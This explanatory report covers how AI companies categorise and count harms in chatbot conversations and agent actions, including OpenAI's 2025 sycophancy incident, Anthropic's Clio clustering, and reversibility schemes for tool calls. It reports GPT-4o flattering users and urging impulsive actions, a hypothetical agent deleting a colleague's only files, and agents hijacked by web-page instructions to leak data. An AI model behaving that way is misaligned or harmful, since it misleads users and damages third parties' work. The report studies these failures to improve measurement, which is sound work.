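Some failures do little harm, as when someone asks for a funny poem and gets a solemn one. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where programmers can run the code and see that it doesn't work. A patient who receives a wrong answer about a medicine often can't check it, so a company that relies on complaints will tend to find problems where users need the least protection.

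### The sycophancy test that OpenAI didn't have

User feedback can favour harmful behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

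Several changes had each looked beneficial on their own, including one that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable.

Before release, automated tests of ability and behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could stop a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

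Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and happy users, and released the update. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning users to the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI's rules in the Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no score for it when deciding whether to launch, so it gave the testers' unease less weight than the scores it did have. A sycophancy test might not have caught every form of the behaviour, but it would have given OpenAI a specific reason to wait.

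OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It has since published sycophancy results, starting with the safety documentation for GPT-5 in August 2025. These results show that sycophancy is now a category in OpenAI's testing, but outsiders can't tell from them how bad a score would have to be to stop a release.

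The company also admitted that it hadn't focused on how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. These conversations are a small share of messages, so a team that ranked its tests by topic size would have put tests of personal advice near the bottom.

### Persuasion leaves the tracked list

Nine days before the GPT-4o update began, OpenAI deliberately removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for new abilities that could cause severe harm. The first version had treated persuasion as one of the main risks. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the highest threshold for persuasion was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

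The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A second group of "research categories" covers risks that OpenAI still needs to understand better, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, but neither group includes persuasion.

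OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI held that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to satisfy, because opinions usually change gradually and can change back. That criterion would exclude most harms that accumulate over many conversations, however large.

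OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or as a matter for its existing guidelines. thezvi found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing and argued that the company is still responsible even though society also needs to respond.

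OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping a framework about catastrophes short. If every serious problem is on the list, the few that could kill thousands of people may get less attention. Investigators can also find things that no test of a model would reveal, such as hundreds of accounts spreading the same story. But campaign rules and misuse investigations mainly target people who try to manipulate others. They don't measure whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one, or whether it changes the views of someone who only asked for information. The Model Spec does apply to the model's own behaviour, but the sycophancy case shows that a written rule may achieve little without a test.

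Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to its own safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May 2026 to meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and its definition of harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference.

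OpenAI has developed its new category, manipulation, less than the other three. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three before it releases a model, and describes three tiers of capability for each. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release is often the better method, so the categories used in that monitoring matter more. The providers' public usage reports don't estimate political content, so outsiders can't check whether the monitoring works.

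The Preparedness Framework may change again. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, still linked to the April 2025 version.

### Long lists and short ones

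One way to address missing categories is to write a longer list. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents HARM66+, which divides at least 66 types of harm into 11 categories. The harms range from bodily injury and job loss to harm to animals. The scheme also records who or what suffers the harm, whether it is reversible, and how long it lasts. These extra fields would help record slow harms such as psychological harm, which Khan and Prithula describe as partly reversible but often persistent.

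One example is a university that uses AI to grade essays. A standard review would check data quality, bias and security. Using HARM66+ would add students' loss of control over their education, the stress of unexplained judgements, and declining trust in degrees. A list of 12 hazards for testing chatbots would help little here.

Khan and Prithula checked the list against more than 1,500 AI incidents and against harms in 16 works of science fiction. These checks test the list's coverage. Testing its reliability would mean giving two people the same conversations and counting how often they chose the same entries. Some entries look hard to tell apart. "Truth and Knowledge Manipulation" and "Collapse of Epistemic Trust" are in the same category, and fraud appears under both corporate harm and personal finance. In one of their examples, a student's loss of control relates to three entries, with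 two more to consider.

A longer list also produces more false labels. Suppose a classifier asks one yes-or-no question for each of k types of harm, and wrongly answers yes with probability f. If the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless conversation gets at least one false label is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 0.5%, this is about 6% for 12 types and 28% for 66. Real errors tend to occur together, which would lower both figures. The longer list would still produce more false alarms unless its questions were more precise.

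A long list of harm types can also leave too few conversations in each type to report. If 1% of 100,000 conversations involve harm and each fits one type, an even split over 66 types leaves about 15 conversations per type. Real harms are unevenly distributed, so many types would have fewer than ten. A suppression threshold like Google's would remove those types, which might include the rare harms the long list was chosen to make visible.

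*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) names four qualities of a good measure, which also apply to harm labels. A measure should capture what it is meant to (validity), give consistent results (reliability), be practical to carry out (feasibility) and help people make decisions (usability). The paper puts validity first, because an invalid measure shouldn't be used however consistent it is. Short lists usually do better on reliability and feasibility, but they can still be invalid, so a team could get the same wrong result every time. The paper cites research in which toxicity measures ignored differences of dialect and culture, and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content.

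A short list of categories, checked against a long one, is the sensible choice for counting harms in usage data. A team can use the long list as a checklist at the design stage, discussing each entry without having to label a million conversations with it. The team can then pick perhaps a dozen categories, including some for harm that arises from permitted requests and some that apply to a user's whole history. Classifiers can assign these broad categories first and apply narrower ones only to the conversations they flag. The short list also needs a residual category for conversations that seem harmful but fit nothing else, and people should regularly read a sample of those. If a dozen of them involve a chatbot that agrees with everything its users believe, the team can add a category for that behavior.

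## Letting the categories come from the data

A team can read a few hundred conversations that fit no category, but a large chatbot service has millions. Clustering can search all of them for uses nobody thought to list, such as religion and online earning in the four-country study of ChatGPT. But someone still has to decide what the computer compares, how finely it divides the results and how large a group must be to appear.

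### How Clio builds its categories

Anthropic's Clio is unusually well documented because Tamkin and colleagues published its prompts and most of its settings in 2024. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights, according to the company's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

The analyst first chooses a sample and one or more facets. Software can compute some facets directly, such as the number of turns. For the others, Claude reads each conversation and answers in at most two sentences of English, leaving out names.

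An embedding model then converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the lists work like coordinates on a map. Two answers about repairing a dishwasher lie close together, and one about a trigonometry problem lies far from both.

Next, the k-means algorithm divides the map into k groups. It starts with k centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

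total = sum over all answers of (distance from the answer to its group's centre)²

k-means assigns every answer to exactly one group, so it has no residual category. A conversation unlike any other still goes into the nearest group.

Claude then writes a short name and a two-sentence description for each group, after seeing 50 random answers from the group and the 50 closest answers from outside it. The name and description should fit the first set but not the second.

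A large sample can produce thousands of groups, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader headings, removes duplicates, assigns each group to one heading and renames the headings to match their contents. The top level can be very general. In WildChat, one user's request for help reducing the load on a graphics processor and another's question about philosophical concepts both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

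Before analysts see the results, Clio applies its suppression thresholds, and a model removes any group whose description contains private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so an analyst can afford to rerun it with different settings.

### How accurate the clusters were in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. They also tested the system on artificial conversations that Claude had written about known topics.

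| What they checked | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Assignment to clusters | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 97% clearly belonged |
| Claude's rating of how concerning a conversation was, from 1 to 5 | The same 200 conversations | Correlation of 0.84 with human ratings |
| Whole system, ordinary topics | 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics | 94% under the right topic |
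| Whole system, concerning topics | 19,488 artificial conversations on 18 topics | 84% under the right topic |

These are good results, but the artificial conversations were easier to sort than real ones. Claude wrote each one about a single topic, whereas Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several.

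The test also supplied the correct top-level headings. When Clio generated its own, it put a significant fraction of the conversations about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where someone studying political influence would have little reason to look.

### Misuse that the clusters revealed

Clio also found coordinated misuse beyond the search-engine spam. One large cluster came from automated accounts using the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Other accounts were reselling access to Claude. A search for matching text would have missed some of these operations, which Clio found by grouping conversations by meaning.

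For this work, Anthropic's safety team turns off the suppression thresholds, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. These successes are therefore weak evidence that similar misuse would appear in the clusters Anthropic publishes.

Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to check their fixed safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and the team compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The clusters where the two measures disagreed were the most useful, because the team could improve the classifiers for those kinds of conversation. The classifiers often flagged harmless résumé advice and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

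### What the analyst still decides

The facet determines what the clusters can be about. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford team applied 17 facets to its sample of Claude conversations and obtained 891 clusters. Grouping the conversations by the user's request produced 185 detailed clusters, and grouping them by descriptions of high-stakes tasks produced 61. Without a facet on high-stakes tasks, those conversations would have been spread among ordinary requests for legal, financial or other help.

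Small changes in a facet's wording can also produce misleading categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Outside researchers in its 2026 pilot first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic removed one facet from a University of Oxford study because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted the descriptions.

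The number of clusters, k, determines how detailed the categories are. If nearly all of the Stanford study's roughly 250,000 conversations went into its 185 request clusters, the average cluster held about 1,350. A use that appeared in only 100 conversations would probably share a cluster with a more common one. A larger k separates smaller groups, but it also splits common topics into several clusters and leaves more clusters below the suppression threshold.

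Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret because publishing them could let abusers work out how much coordinated traffic they could send before it formed its own cluster. That is a good reason, but the secrecy means outsiders cannot judge how small a group the system could have found.

The suppression threshold sets a limit that can be calculated. If m is the minimum number of conversations and n is the sample size, then

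smallest share that can appear = m / n

If m is 100 and n is 250,000, a use must make up at least 0.04% of conversations to get its own cluster. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a harm could occur almost 40,000 times a day and still fall below that threshold. Even a harm above the threshold may not get its own cluster, because k-means may group it with something similar. The threshold also applies to the number of accounts, so a few people with many dangerous conversations would not meet it.

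Anthropic merges some groups that fall below the threshold instead of dropping them, so a published cluster may combine distinct activities. A rare harm can end up under a harmless-sounding name.

The limit will probably rise, because Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after privacy testing at Imperial College London. The testers couldn't identify any users from the pilot's clusters, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Raising m fivefold would raise the smallest visible share fivefold, unless the sample also grew. At about $49 per 100,000 conversations, a larger sample is probably the cheapest way to keep small groups visible without weakening privacy.

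Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

### How clusters can overstate harm

In August 2026, Anthropic published the guidance it had written to help its research partners interpret their clusters. Much of it is about the opposite error, in which clusters make conversations look worse than they were.

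Misleading clusters can come from a facet that requires an answer for every conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a facet about the user's attitude to running. Claude might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. A facet about what Claude did wrong has the same flaw. If 3% of conversations contain a real problem, Claude will still name a problem for the other 97%, and all of them will end up in clusters named after problems.

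The naming prompts add to this by telling Claude not to hesitate to describe harmful topics specifically. The prompts for the higher levels of the hierarchy also state that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". The same prompts tell Claude to assume neither good nor bad faith, but Anthropic acknowledges that the overall effect favours finding harm over avoiding false alarms.

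Claude also tends to name an issue, however small, when asked to describe harms. In the guidance's examples, it may label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". If the chatbot gave the nurse the right dose in one plain sentence, a facet about Claude's mistakes could count that answer as a failure.

Biases in summarising conversations and naming clusters can build on each other. In the 2024 tests, when a summary of a long conversation left something out, it usually kept the more harmful requests. Cluster names then tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations in the cluster. For example, a cluster of 1,000 conversations whose name mentions "uncredentialed legal advice" may consist mostly of questions about how a tenancy agreement works.

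The 2024 accuracy figures covered facets about topics, so they are not evidence of accuracy here. Anthropic warns against citing them for facets that judge Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions.

Anthropic recommends these precautions:

- Give every such facet an explicit answer such as "nothing notable", or use a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering.
- Use classifiers with fixed categories to estimate prevalence, and use clusters to learn what each category contains.
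- Don't read much into differences in cluster size, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters and one topic can be split between several.

This advice is convenient for Anthropic because it discourages people from quoting alarming cluster names, but it is also correct, and readers can check much of it against the published prompts. A "nothing notable" option creates a new risk, because Claude may choose it when the harm is subtle. People should therefore read a sample of the conversations Claude labels this way, where privacy rules allow.

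### Harm categories from Reddit posts

Chat logs can't reveal a harm that people never mention to the chatbot. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead looked for harms in what people wrote about AI on Reddit.

They selected the 1,000 Reddit forums with the highest proportions of posts about AI harm and collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. An LLM classifier kept 575,000 that appeared to describe harms or fears about AI. The model then listed the specific concerns in each post, such as "API token leaks" or "sycophancy and excessive agreement". It merged the resulting 1.6 million concerns in batches until about 43,000 remained, then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories and labelled every post with all that applied. They spent about $3,500 on computing.

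The researchers gave the model no existing harm taxonomy, but their instructions still shaped the result. They asked for "actionable" categories with two to eight subcategories each. Dropping the 23,000 least common concepts also had much the same effect as a suppression threshold.

Two researchers then compared the Reddit categories with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The categories fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered eight, and left out three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. There was a category for cyberattacks but none for weapons development. Some posts discussed the missing subjects, but too few to produce a category.

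Rowe and colleagues also name four harms that the MIT catalogue lacks: unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, training on people's data without consent, the burden of premature AI adoption at work, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. The first three are arguably finer divisions of existing entries, because the researchers themselves match the relevant Reddit categories to broader MIT subdomains such as inequality and competition. They list no match for grief over a companion, so it is the clearest case of a missing category.

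About 8,500 posts, or 1.5%, expressed this grief. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Some people described the loss as a bereavement, while others just wanted to choose a tone. A safety test of GPT-4o's replies could not have measured this harm, because the harm came from the decision to withdraw the model.

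The number of posts is a poor guide to how common or serious a harm is. "Low-Severity Annoyances and Minor Inconveniences" had more than 99,000 posts, about 18 times as many as severe mental health crises and self-harm. About 41,000 others expressed anxiety or existential distress about AI. That distress may be harmful in itself, but it doesn't show that the feared events had happened.

Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The study excluded comments and posts of fewer than 50 words, and more than 70% of the posts it kept described harm to the writer. People who don't know that AI has harmed them can't post about it. A patient who received the wrong dose because a nurse followed a chatbot's advice would probably never learn that a chatbot was involved.

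The first filter kept some irrelevant posts and missed some relevant ones. In a check of 100 posts, 50 kept by the filter and 50 rejected, only 70% of the kept posts described AI harm. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it kept would be false alarms. Rowe and colleagues report that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts, but that figure applies to a sample with equal numbers of kept and rejected posts.

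In the full collection, rejected posts outnumber kept ones by nine to one. The reported figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was relevant. If 2% of all rejected posts were relevant, the filter missed more than 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80% of the total. One post is too little evidence for a firm estimate, but the filter probably found less than 97% of the relevant posts in the whole collection.

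### Using fixed categories and clusters together

Clusters are better than fixed categories for finding what the categories leave out, but worse for counting. A team with access to conversations can combine the two, as in the following invented example of a company whose list includes "emotional support" but nothing about discontinued companions.

1. Start with the fixed list. Draw a random sample and have an LLM classifier answer a yes-or-no question for each category. These answers provide the estimates of prevalence. In the example, 2% of 200,000 conversations involve emotional support.

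2. Cluster the conversations within each broad category, and separately cluster those that matched nothing. Use at least two facets, perhaps one about the task and one about how the exchange affected the user, and allow "nothing notable" as an answer. Within emotional support, the company finds a cluster of people who miss an earlier version of the chatbot.

3. Check that each cluster holds together. *CALLIOPE* (2026), which describes a similar system that works without embeddings, includes a suitable test. A model sees several summaries from one cluster and one from an unrelated cluster, and has to pick the odd one out. With five summaries, guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so a cluster that scores close to that is probably a mixture. Taking the odd summary from a neighbouring cluster would make the test stricter.

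4. Repeat the clustering with a different k and a reworded facet. A group that appears each time is more likely to reflect the conversations than the settings.

5. Compare the clusters with the fixed labels, as Anthropic's safety team did. Where a cluster looks concerning but few of its conversations have a harm label, authorised staff should read some of them. They may find a missing category, or only an alarming cluster name.

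6. Turn a confirmed cluster into a fixed category. Write a definition with examples of what does and doesn't belong, and then count it in a new random sample. Apply it to older data too, or the harm will seem to have begun when the company started counting it. In the example, the new category matches 600 of 200,000 conversations, or 0.3%. The company can now measure whether that share rises when it retires another model.

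7. Search for rare and severe harms separately. Use a specific question, a much larger sample and no suppression threshold, restrict access to the results, and publish only a total. If a search of n random conversations finds no cases, the true share is probably below 3/n, or three in a million for a sample of one million. That limit holds only if the classifier would have recognised every case.

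8. Every few months, compare the list with sources outside the chats, such as user complaints, Reddit posts and the MIT catalogue. People upset about a discontinued companion may complain on Reddit and never mention it to the chatbot that replaced it.

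## Classifying what AI agents do

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running code or sending email. Each use of a tool is a "tool call", and one instruction can lead to many. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred.

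Categories designed for conversations describe what the user asked for. With a chatbot, the request often shows what kind of harm is possible, because a reply changes nothing until a person acts on it. An agent acts by itself, so the risk depends on what it has access to, whether anyone can undo what it does, and how closely a person supervises it. "Sort out my flight to Rome" is labeled as travel whether the agent lists fares or buys a non-refundable ticket with a saved card.

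Statistics that appear to describe chat can also include agent activity. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns and 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool in one week of June 2026. Anthropic's June 2026 index counts both chats and sessions in Cowork, its agent for office work, as "Claude conversations".

### What the main studies label

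Some studies label what people ask agents to do. Johnston and colleagues did this for Codex, and *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) does it for the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Anthropic's Claude Code study labels whole sessions, while its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also examines single tool calls. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classifies the tools that developers publish for agents. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates tools and calls by whether anyone can reverse their effects.

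| Study | Unit of analysis | Categories | Sample | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Request | Six topics, divided into subtopics and 90 tasks | Agent requests from 100,000 users, July–October 2025 | Productivity 36%, learning 21% |
| Johnston and colleagues | Request | Tasks, by the outcome the user wants | 4% of users outside OpenAI, May–June 2026 | Software work is the most common use |
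| Anthropic, Claude Code | Session | Nine kinds of work | About 400,000 sessions, October 2025–April 2026 | 56% write, fix, test or orchestrate code |
| Anthropic, API | Tool call | Risk, autonomy, safeguards, human involvement, reversibility | 998,481 calls, late 2025–early 2026 | 0.8% appear irreversible |
| Stein | Published tool | Perception, reasoning or action; narrow or general purpose; stakes | 177,436 tools, November 2024–February 2026 | Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads |
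| Waghmare and Sufi | Tool, with rules for particular calls | Five reversibility classes | 536 tools, November 2026 | 21.5% in the hardest class to undo |

The Perplexity topics are broad, but some of the 90 tasks come close to describing risk. "Search or filter emails" is separate from "delete or unsubscribe emails", and adding a product to a cart is separate from buying it. An analyst could add up the tasks that change something, but the total would be incomplete because Yang and colleagues left out business users and requests that triggered several calls to outside software. They describe these multi-call requests as rare and excluded them to make the user's intent clear, but a long chain of calls offers more chances for something to go wrong.

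The classifier in the Codex study labels the outcome a user requested rather than any incidental tool use along the way. This suits a study of work, but accidents can happen during those steps. In a typical Claude Code session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The user's request therefore gives little information about the choices that could do damage.

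### Access, supervision and reversibility

In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, based on a workshop with about 140 experts. The participants suggested seven ways to classify agent tools, including by access, reversibility, autonomy and how easily someone can monitor the effects. NIST turned two of these ideas into tables. One sorts tools by function, and the other sorts them by permission to read or write and by whether the agent works in a trusted environment. The open internet counts as untrusted, partly because a web page can contain instructions meant to hijack the agent.

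Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, applied the functional categories to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. The growth in action tools shows that developers increasingly want agents that can change things. But a download doesn't show that an agent used the tool, and Stein had to assume that each installation used every tool in the package. Stein took the measure of stakes from O\*NET's ratings of occupations, so a harmless tool can look high-stakes if it belongs to a high-stakes job. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

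Anthropic's API study gives a more direct view of what agents do. Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

As with chats, these shares depend heavily on the unit. Anthropic acknowledges that sampling calls gives too much weight to agents that make many of them. If a session has 40 calls and 0.8% of calls are irreversible, the chance of at least one in the session is

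1 − (1 − 0.008)⁴⁰ ≈ 27%

This assumes that irreversible calls occur independently. The share of sessions would be lower if a few agents made most of those calls.

The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. It is also weak evidence of how well people were supervising. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But they also interrupted more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many were probably still watching. A useful label would record whether someone had a real chance to stop an action before it took effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly calls asking after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

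Waghmare and Sufi offer the most detailed scheme for reversibility, with classes from R0 to R4. R0 covers calls that only read data. After an R1 call, the agent or its user can restore the earlier state exactly, while an R2 call leaves a limited difference that the user accepts. R3 is the default for destructive calls within a closed system. R4 includes any call that the classifier doesn't recognise. It also includes messages to outsiders, because deleting a message doesn't make people forget it.

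Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, permission to put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. The same tool call can therefore be R1 in a company that keeps backups and R3 in one that doesn't. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and matched the original on only 75. Some of the labels differed because of disagreement about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have noticed the change. This was not an independent test, but it suggests that the definitions need work before different companies could use them to produce comparable figures.

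### An agent tidies a shared folder

In a hypothetical example, an office worker asks an agent to tidy a shared project folder. The agent makes 120 tool calls: 70 to list or read files, 44 to move them, and 6 to delete what look like old copies. Four of the deleted files are the worker's own duplicates. The other two are a colleague's only copies of some survey results, and the colleague is on holiday.

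| Label | What an analyst would record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Work task | Filing or organising documents | The deletion and its victim |
| Topic, under Perplexity's scheme | Productivity and workflow; account management; "manage files" | Whether the agent read, moved or deleted files |
| Policy | Probably no violation | An accident that followed a permitted request |
| Action | Six deletions, with write access and no approval for each one | The colleague's loss, unless the record includes who owns each file |

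The broad work category could be even less informative than the table suggests. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* describes 1.2 million sessions sorted into 20 kinds of work. The largest, "business process and operations", accounted for 33.4% of use, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A session spent tidying a folder would probably fall into that category whether or not the user lost a file.

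Action labels identify the deletions, but separating the four harmless ones from the two harmful ones requires labels that also reflect the call's arguments, the details the agent passes to the tool, such as which files to delete. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk this way, so a narrow deletion and an unfiltered bulk deletion can get different ratings even when the agent uses the same tool. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) adds a field for the affected party, with options that include the user, a third party and the public. In that scheme, an analyst could record a completed action that harmed a third party's files, with a severity of 4 out of 5 if the data loss was serious.

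Whether anyone can undo the deletion depends on what happens next. If the folder has a recycle bin, the worker may be able to restore both files within minutes. But if another colleague has already sent a client a report without the survey results, restoring the files won't undo any decisions the client has based on it. Restoring the whole folder from a backup could also erase work done since the backup. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in tests on single files, where restoring an earlier copy erased later edits. Merging the versions preserved edits to separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision.

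### What action labels cost

Labelling every action in Anthropic's 400,000 Claude Code sessions, rather than giving each session one label, would take roughly 16 million labels, assuming about four turns per session and ten actions per turn. Labelling a random sample of actions takes much less work and is good enough for estimating each category's share, but it breaks up the sequences of actions. Another way to reduce the work, which keeps the sequences intact, is to mark read-only actions with simple rules and then have an LLM classifier examine the rest with the whole session as context.

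Privacy is harder to protect because the details that make a label useful also reveal things about the user. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, created 1,000 artificial users and had an agent carry out tasks for them in travel, health, shopping and career learning. Other language models then tried to infer 17 facts about each user from the tool calls alone, without seeing the conversation. They were right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when they guessed without any data.

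Most of the useful evidence came from the tools' arguments and results. Linking a user's activity across all four areas raised the success rate to 32.77%. An analyst studying the folder would want this same information, to see which files the agent deleted and whether it had done so before. The models correctly recovered specific identifiers in only 35 of 16,000 attempts, and real users may behave differently from artificial ones. Even so, removing names from a log doesn't make it anonymous. Companies could assign the labels where the logs are already stored and share only the totals.

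Often no single company has the whole log. Anthropic can follow a complete session in its own product, Claude Code, but it can't reliably link its customers' API calls into sessions. It also can't see whether a customer's employee checks the result later, or whether an apparent financial trade was real or part of a test. Several of its highest-risk clusters seem to be security tests. In the folder example, the model's developer might see the deletion, but the customer knows who owned the files and whether anyone recovered them.

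*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes reducing this dependence on logs by scoring the code that runs an agent, without observing the agent at work. Scoring the code could show whether the program requires approval before a deletion, but counting how many deletions went wrong would still require records of use.

### Risks that still have no agreed category

NIST wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools. Since then, its AI centre has launched a standards initiative for agents, and several of the schemes above have appeared. These schemes still handle some risks poorly or in incompatible ways.

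**Harmful sequences.** Reading a private file or opening a web page may be harmless on its own, but an agent that does both can leak the file's contents through the web address. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats calls that can send data out as R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have triggered an approval request in all 29 recorded attacks where they could identify the harmful action. A rule covering only calls that write would have caught 18. The stricter rule added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The recordings all involved one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the extra 11 cases depended on treating web visits as a possible leak. The result still supports labelling sequences as well as single calls.

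A click in a web browser can open a news story or transfer someone's savings. General-purpose tools like browsers made up about half of downloads by the end of Stein's study, and Stein acknowledges that the method can't classify what agents do with them. Researchers need to label the effect of the click, which may be visible only to the website's operator.

**Delegation between agents.** *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) orders 12 classes of action from reading data to creating other agents. It rates moving funds as irreversible but describes creating agents as "amplifying", because the effect depends on what those agents then do. If one agent tells another to clean up a folder and the second deletes files, the schemes don't specify whether to count the deletion under the first agent, the second, or both.

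**Many agents acting alike.** Stein gives the example of financial agents that all withdraw money at the same time and cause a bank run. Each withdrawal could be authorised, correctly executed and small. Stein describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far. Detecting such a pattern would require counting similar actions across many companies within a short period, so no single developer's logs would be enough.

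## How emotional reliance on chatbots was missed and then counted

People rely emotionally on a chatbot when they depend on it for comfort or company so much that their relationships, duties or well-being suffer. This can happen without the chatbot using any tools, so labels for its actions don't help detect it. Each exchange may be friendly, legal and short, and any harm builds up over weeks. For most of 2025, companies' public usage statistics covered only related uses, such as conversations about relationships. That October, OpenAI published an estimate of how many users showed signs of emotional reliance.

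### Why estimates range from 2% to 11%

The highest of three widely quoted figures for emotional use is almost six times the lowest. The lowest comes from the 2025 ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues, the next from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), and the highest from the *Harvard Business Review* ranking for 2026. Neodata's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* reports that this ranking put therapy and emotional support first for the second year running.

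| Source | Share | Denominator | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.9% | ChatGPT messages | Messages mainly about relationships or personal reflection |
| Anthropic | 2.9% | Claude.ai conversations | Personal exchanges driven by emotional or psychological needs |
| *Harvard Business Review* | 11% | Nearly 13,000 examples of AI use found online | Therapy and emotional support |

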